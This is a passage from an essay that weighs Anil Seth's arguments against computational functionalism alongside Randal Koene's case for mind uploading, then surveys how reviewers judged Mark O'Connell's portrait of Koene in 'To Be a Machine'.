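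The team tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and only seven met all the criteria. The escape signal didn't reach the leg muscles' motor neuron until the researchers added a connection by hand, because the map leaves out the electrical junctions that help carry the signal in a real fly. Any odour activated about 68 per cent of the cells that encode smells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a living fly, until the team reduced one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength. Biologists already knew how these fly circuits should behave, but they don't know this for most circuits in a human brain.

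Minnick and colleagues also tested behaviour that flies generally share, not the habits of the particular female whose brain was mapped. A simulated fly's ability to find food is no evidence either way about whether it experiences anything.

### Seth's case for life

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, supplies much of the argument that O'Connell's objections lack. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (January 2026), Seth argues against computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is sufficient for consciousness. This view is narrower than functionalism in general, since a brain might do important things that aren't computations.

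Seth first argues that brains have no clean division between software and hardware. Some neurons, for example, appear to fire to clear away waste from their own metabolism. A perfect silicon substitute would then need a metabolism too, so Seth thinks Chalmers's replacement story fails at the first step. He adds that a computation stays the same whether its steps take a microsecond or a million years, while living things and conscious experience are bound to physical time. If he is right, Koene can't assume that a mind would survive being run a thousand times faster.

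Seth then argues that life itself probably matters. In his account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects the predictions, and its main function is to keep the body alive. Emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from the inside. The process extends to the chemistry of each cell, so he doubts that anyone could extract it and run it elsewhere. His argument is close to what O'Connell says about loving mammals, but it adds a mechanism.

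A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, and Seth thinks a simulated brain would likewise not be conscious unless consciousness is itself a computation. He sees a contradiction in the hopes of people who want to be uploaded, because if only an extremely detailed model of the brain would work, that suggests something other than computation matters.

Koene has a reply to each of these objections. He needs only neurons whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, not perfect ones, and a model could include the effect of waste on a neuron's firing without producing any waste. The need for detail is weaker evidence than Seth suggests. Programmers who emulate an old games console sometimes have to reproduce the timing of its chips very closely, even though the console is a computer. Chalmers also uses the rainstorm example, but he points out that a simulated computer really is a computer,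 so the example doesn't settle whether a mind is more like a rainstorm or a computer.

The claim that minds depend on life is the hardest to dismiss and the least established. Seth says he has no conclusive argument for it and that it remains a minority view. Nathan Gardels, in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, contrasts it with the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google that life is itself computational. If they are right, computers might still have minds even if minds depend on life.

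Seth's conclusion is also compatible with part of Koene's idea. Seth doubts that ordinary digital computers could be conscious, but he doesn't rule out consciousness in other technologies, including analogue devices and synthetic biology. A mind that could move from a brain to one of these would still be substrate-independent in Koene's sense, though it would be much harder to back up or copy.

Neither side has a test that could decide the matter. Chalmers expects most people to be convinced once they have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave as they always did. Seth thinks such impressions are very weak evidence, because a machine might seem conscious even when we know it isn't, just as two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after we measure them.

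## How critics and readers judged the portrait

Most reviewers of *To Be a Machine* judged transhumanists as a group, and only a few mentioned Koene. The book also covers cryonicists, roboticists, people who implant electronics in themselves and a presidential candidate, so praise or criticism of the whole book doesn't necessarily apply to its portrait of Koene.

### Reviews that name Koene

Aiden O'Reilly responded most warmly to Koene and thought the conversations with him were a high point. O'Reilly enjoyed laughing at the more fanatical transhumanists, but he put Koene among the "more formidable" figures, whose research, money or political influence makes them harder to dismiss. At times he went back to check credentials, to be sure he was reading the plans of working scientists and not "speculation from basement dwellers". He also assumed these scientists would speak more guardedly to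 a peer-review panel than they did to O'Connell, which is probably right, given how careful Koene was at McGill.

In The New Atlantis, Rachello explains Koene's idea by comparing minds to music. A song is the same song on a CD or as an MP3, and in Koene's view something similar should be possible for a person. She then criticises the outlook she thinks O'Connell found among Koene and his associates. She argues that it tolerates imprecision, which means that somebody selects certain aspects of a human being and discards the rest as irrelevant.

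This is a fair description of how Koene works, since system identification begins with an engineer deciding which signals matter. Koene would say that the brain already ignores the fine noise. But that concerns only what a brain needs to function. Rachello is asking what makes somebody human, and the answer might include things an engineer would leave out.

Two other reviewers name Koene without judging his chapter separately. Mills (2019), in *Book Bites*, describes Koene's aim as a digital copy of the self that could exist in any body technology permits, but calls Carboncopies a company when it is a non-profit. Piero Scaruffi, who has written a book on artificial intelligence, lists Koene among the "gurus" of mind uploading. Scaruffi thinks transhumanism has plenty of visionaries and investors but few inventors, and that it mostly relies on what others in Silicon Valley invent. This is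 partly true of Koene, who relied heavily on other people's experiments but had also done his own research.

Scaruffi wrongly complains that O'Connell didn't interview the sceptics. Brian Dillon's review of the book for 4Columns mentions a scientist who told O'Connell that a brain is less like a laptop than like birds flocking or fish swimming in a shoal. The same scientist appears in *Who wants to live forever*, The Irish Times' interview with O'Connell. Scaruffi's own list of people in the book includes Miguel Nicolelis, the neuroscientist who disputes Koene's case in Gizmodo.

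### Verdicts on uploaders as a group

Parkinson-Bennett doesn't name Koene in the Dublin Review of Books, but he criticizes people who want to upload their minds. He suspects that transhumanists don't read novels, and he thinks they can't imagine that a hugely enhanced mind might not be good. He also asks who would own the uploaded minds.

These descriptions may fit some of O'Connell's subjects, but they fit Koene poorly. He got the idea of uploading from a novel. By 2011 he was already worrying about minds that rewrite their own rewards, and about who might own the information in them. The Irish Times reporter likewise writes that few transhumanists worry about who owns the servers, but Koene evidently does.

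The historian W. Patrick McCray (2017), in *Silicon Valley's Bonfire of the Vainglorious*, calls the uploaders "coders", to distinguish them from the "cooks" who hope to extend life with drugs and genetics. He says the coders think uploading will require a detailed understanding of consciousness. Koene thinks it won't, which is why he compares engineers to a bricklayer copying a bridge. McCray also objects that costly life-extension research may crowd out simpler ways of helping people, such as clean water and universal health care. That objection has little force against whole brain emulation in 2012, when by Koene's estimate very little money was going into it.

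In *The Great Hard Drive in the Sky*, Jonathan Beckman compares life as an upload to voluntary locked-in syndrome, with no sex and no cricket. His reaction to the idea of disembodied data is understandable, but the Oxford roadmap included a simulated or robotic body for emulations because of much the same concern.

### Is the book fair?

In the Los Angeles Review of Books, Nicole Clark made the most serious accusation of unfairness. She wrote that O'Connell's subjects "read like caricatures", that he had portrayed all transhumanists as extremists, and that he trivialised their beliefs by infantilising their leaders. She objected because she worried that people who underestimate the movement won't notice its politics, particularly its attitude to disability.

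Clark takes much of her evidence from the chapter about Zoltan Istvan, who campaigned for president in 2016 in a coffin-shaped bus. She writes that Istvan was saving himself for sex robots, but that was his companion, Roen Horn, according to The Ringer's interview with O'Connell, *Mark O'Connell's Journey Among the Immortalists*. She may still be right that the people on the bus come across as cartoons. Her charge is much less convincing for Koene, since O'Reilly took the science more seriously after reading that part of the book than he had expected to.

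A reader on the website timeteam calls the book "a hatchet job", for a different reason. This reader agrees that most of the subjects are easy targets, "a little loopy" and unrealistic about timing, but objects to O'Connell's doubts about a materialist view of the mind. The reader argues that anyone sensible accepts that view, and that accepting it removes most or all of the barriers to a very long transhuman life. That doesn't follow, because a mind could be entirely physical and still depend on living tissue. But the reader is right that O'Connell can easily make this generation of futurists look foolish without showing that their aims are impossible.

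Most other reviewers thought O'Connell was fair. McCray, writing in the same journal as Clark, found the book open-minded and said its critical analysis "never veers into condescension". Beckman praised O'Connell for portraying his subjects vividly and fairly. According to an excerpt on the review site Book Marks, the Financial Times reviewer, whom The Week's bookshop names as Clive Cookson, thought O'Connell showed sympathy even as he mocked the movement's absurdities. Annabel, an editor of the website Shiny New Books, wrote that O'Connell asks questions without judging.

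This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of these reviewers were at least as sceptical as O'Connell, and someone who already finds transhumanists ridiculous can easily miss his sympathy and enjoy the jokes. McCray includes "grifters, and con artists" among the book's subjects. O'Connell told The Ringer that he had sometimes felt he was hearing a sales pitch, but he didn't think any of his subjects were merely selling snake oil. A reader called tom_in_london described the book's subjects as "mad and rather pathetic".

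The reviewer for The Stinging Fly, an Irish literary magazine, describes the tone more exactly. The reviewer thinks O'Connell's empathy saves the book from being a parade of eccentrics, and that he makes even the oddest fanatics relatable but can also demolish people with irony when he wants to. The reviewer's examples, neither of which is about Koene, are Ray Kurzweil, whose cosmology O'Connell describes in the language of corporate project management, and a gerontologist whose colleagues supposedly avoid his work because they fear it would convince them.

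The amount of space a subject gets also seems to matter. McFarlane complained that O'Connell sometimes introduces so many eccentrics so quickly that the reader feels like a stranger at a party, trying to memorise names. She found the writing warm and humorous when he spent longer with one person, as he does with Koene. Even so, the ending of Koene's chapter fits a formula that Beckman found in too many chapters, in which O'Connell questions a man with strange beliefs, decides that the man is genuinely weird, and finds reassurance in his baby son.

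Rebecca Foster doubted whether O'Connell was the right person to write the book. In Bookish Beck's *Wellcome Book Prize Shortlist* (2018), she described him as pessimistic and not naturally sympathetic to transhumanism. She told a commenter, Laura, that she didn't see him "even entertaining any of the possibilities". Laura had found him less sceptical about the subjects that interested her. O'Connell thought obsessively about whole brain emulation for weeks, which suggests that Laura is closer to the truth, at least about Koene.

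O'Connell told Gaffney that many of the ideas repelled him, but that he hoped the book never lost its "core of empathy", because he too began from the feeling that death is unacceptable. He left only one person in the book unnamed, a corporate speaker at a London meeting who told him that writers would become obsolete. O'Connell then caught the man fishing a pistachio shell out of his shirt, and included the detail as petty revenge. He thought it would be unfair to identify the man, since he was in the book only as a target for ridicule.

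O'Connell was less scrupulous about comedy in general. When The Millions asked about Horn, he said he would have toned the character down in a novel, but that in non-fiction "the more ridiculous the better". He also said he had wanted to avoid the kind of travel writing that laughs at strange Americans, and that his subjects came to seem "way more human" to him. Both attitudes show in reviewers' descriptions of the book, and they probably explain why Clark and McCray read it so differently.

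Two of the book's subjects were happy with it. Istvan reviewed the book favourably on Amazon, writing that he knew of no other prominent writer outside the movement who had researched it so thoroughly. O'Connell told The Ringer that Horn was fine with his portrait and thought it good promotion. Both men wanted publicity, so their approval is little evidence of whether a neuroscientist would feel fairly treated. O'Connell said he had hardly been in touch with the other subjects. No published reply from Koene or Carboncopies has been found.

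### Is it deep enough?

Critics who liked the book often wanted more argument. Parkinson-Bennett wanted O'Connell to dig deeper into the philosophy, especially the ethics, though he thought the balance between reporting and reflection mostly worked. He fills in some of what he missed with the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that a person continues wherever their memories do. If a prince and a cobbler swapped minds, the person in the cobbler's body would be the prince. By that test, an upload with Koene's memories would be Koene, which is a more definite answer than reviewers report finding in the book.

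The philosopher John Gray (2017) was harsher in *Dear Google, please solve death*. He accused O'Connell of rejecting transhumanism without giving reasons and of seeming to think that reporting his feelings was enough. Gray wanted him to ask whether uploaded information would be the essence of a mind or only "a dim ghost" of one. O'Connell partly concedes the point. He told The Irish Times that he would rather be dead than uploaded, but couldn't "quite intellectually justify" that preference.

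Gray goes too far in saying that O'Connell gives no reasons, since the book contains the paradox about materialism and the point about brains reorganising themselves. Gabrielle Bellot, in Literary Hub, rejects the first because she doesn't think mapping a brain has to be dualist. But O'Connell's arguments are brief passages in a narrative, and he doesn't follow them far enough to find out how Koene might answer.

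Gray also argues that uploaded minds would need computers, which need power and maintenance, and that these depend on institutions that often collapse. In the 1980s he asked some Californian cryonicists how their frozen bodies would survive another century like the last one, with its world wars and the Great Depression. They looked at him blankly. Koene has considered disruption as something that might stop the research, but Gray asks what it would do to minds already uploaded. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants uploading for safety.

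The news report *Cyborg-lit* (2018) quotes Edmund de Waal, who chaired the Wellcome Book Prize judges, calling the book "cogent". But the New York Times reviewer excerpted on Book Marks found only the beginnings of philosophical reflection and nothing close to a coherent social or ethical critique. This reviewer also thought O'Connell had missed the "utter selfishness" of the search for immortality. The charge of selfishness might apply to Koene's wish for time to finish his projects, but his survival argument is about the species.

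Religion is the one theme that several critics thought O'Connell had overworked or left undeveloped. The reviewer for The Humanist called his comparison of transhumanism with religion conventional and said many transhumanists already take it for granted. Clark thought it gave him an excuse to display his knowledge of the Western canon. She saw a better parallel in that both place faith in something unproven, and this parallel bears most directly on Koene's confidence in a conscious emulation.

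How much these criticisms count against the book depends on what O'Connell was trying to do. O'Reilly thought O'Connell was examining his subjects' motives and their "often unexamined beliefs", and the Humanist reviewer, despite complaining about originality, thought he did a brilliant job with the human element. But there are also arguments for a belief such as Koene's functionalism, and knowing how he came to hold it in his teens doesn't tell a reader whether it is true.

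### Is its humanism persuasive?

O'Connell's defence of bodily, mortal life moved many of the reviewers who wanted more philosophy from him, and some thought it was the best part of the book. In his NPR review, republished by Michigan Public as *'To Be A Machine' Digs Into The Meaning Of Humanity*, Jason Heller calls the book a "lucid, soulful pilgrimage" and counts O'Connell's outsider's position among its strengths. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2017) wrote that every page "breathes with his humanity". According to Gleiser, O'Connell keeps asking whether you could still be you without your body, though he knows all along that his answer is no. This is hard to reconcile with O'Connell's statement that he wanted to be won over.

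Of the critics, Dillon best explains how the book's humanism works. He thinks O'Connell takes his subjects' hopes and fears "entirely seriously", and he finds the case for being human in the prose, with its jokes, its sudden drops from high language to low, and its scenes of the author helpless with a hangover or watching his own colonoscopy on a screen. For Dillon, the best reminder of being human is O'Connell's love for his son. Readers who enjoy O'Connell's writing will feel what an upload might lose, but this won't do much to persuade someone who, like Koene, expects a good enough emulation to keep its sense of humour.

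Rachello was moved by the book, which she calls "deeply honest", but she wanted more about what makes people different from both animals and machines. Transhumanists offer a choice between man as an animal and man as a machine, and O'Connell seems to accept that choice and side with the animal when he calls his family mammals. O'Reilly had a similar doubt about the end of Koene's chapter. He couldn't tell whether the line about mammals was the truth or came from a "beaten-down concept of what it is to be human".

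O'Connell's family life doesn't always support his position either. When his small son became upset about death, his wife told the boy that his father was writing about people working on the problem, and that perhaps nobody would have to die by the time he grew up. O'Connell told The Irish Times that this answer worked. The Stinging Fly's reviewer saw a secular couple falling back on the kind of comforting faith they had supposedly given up.
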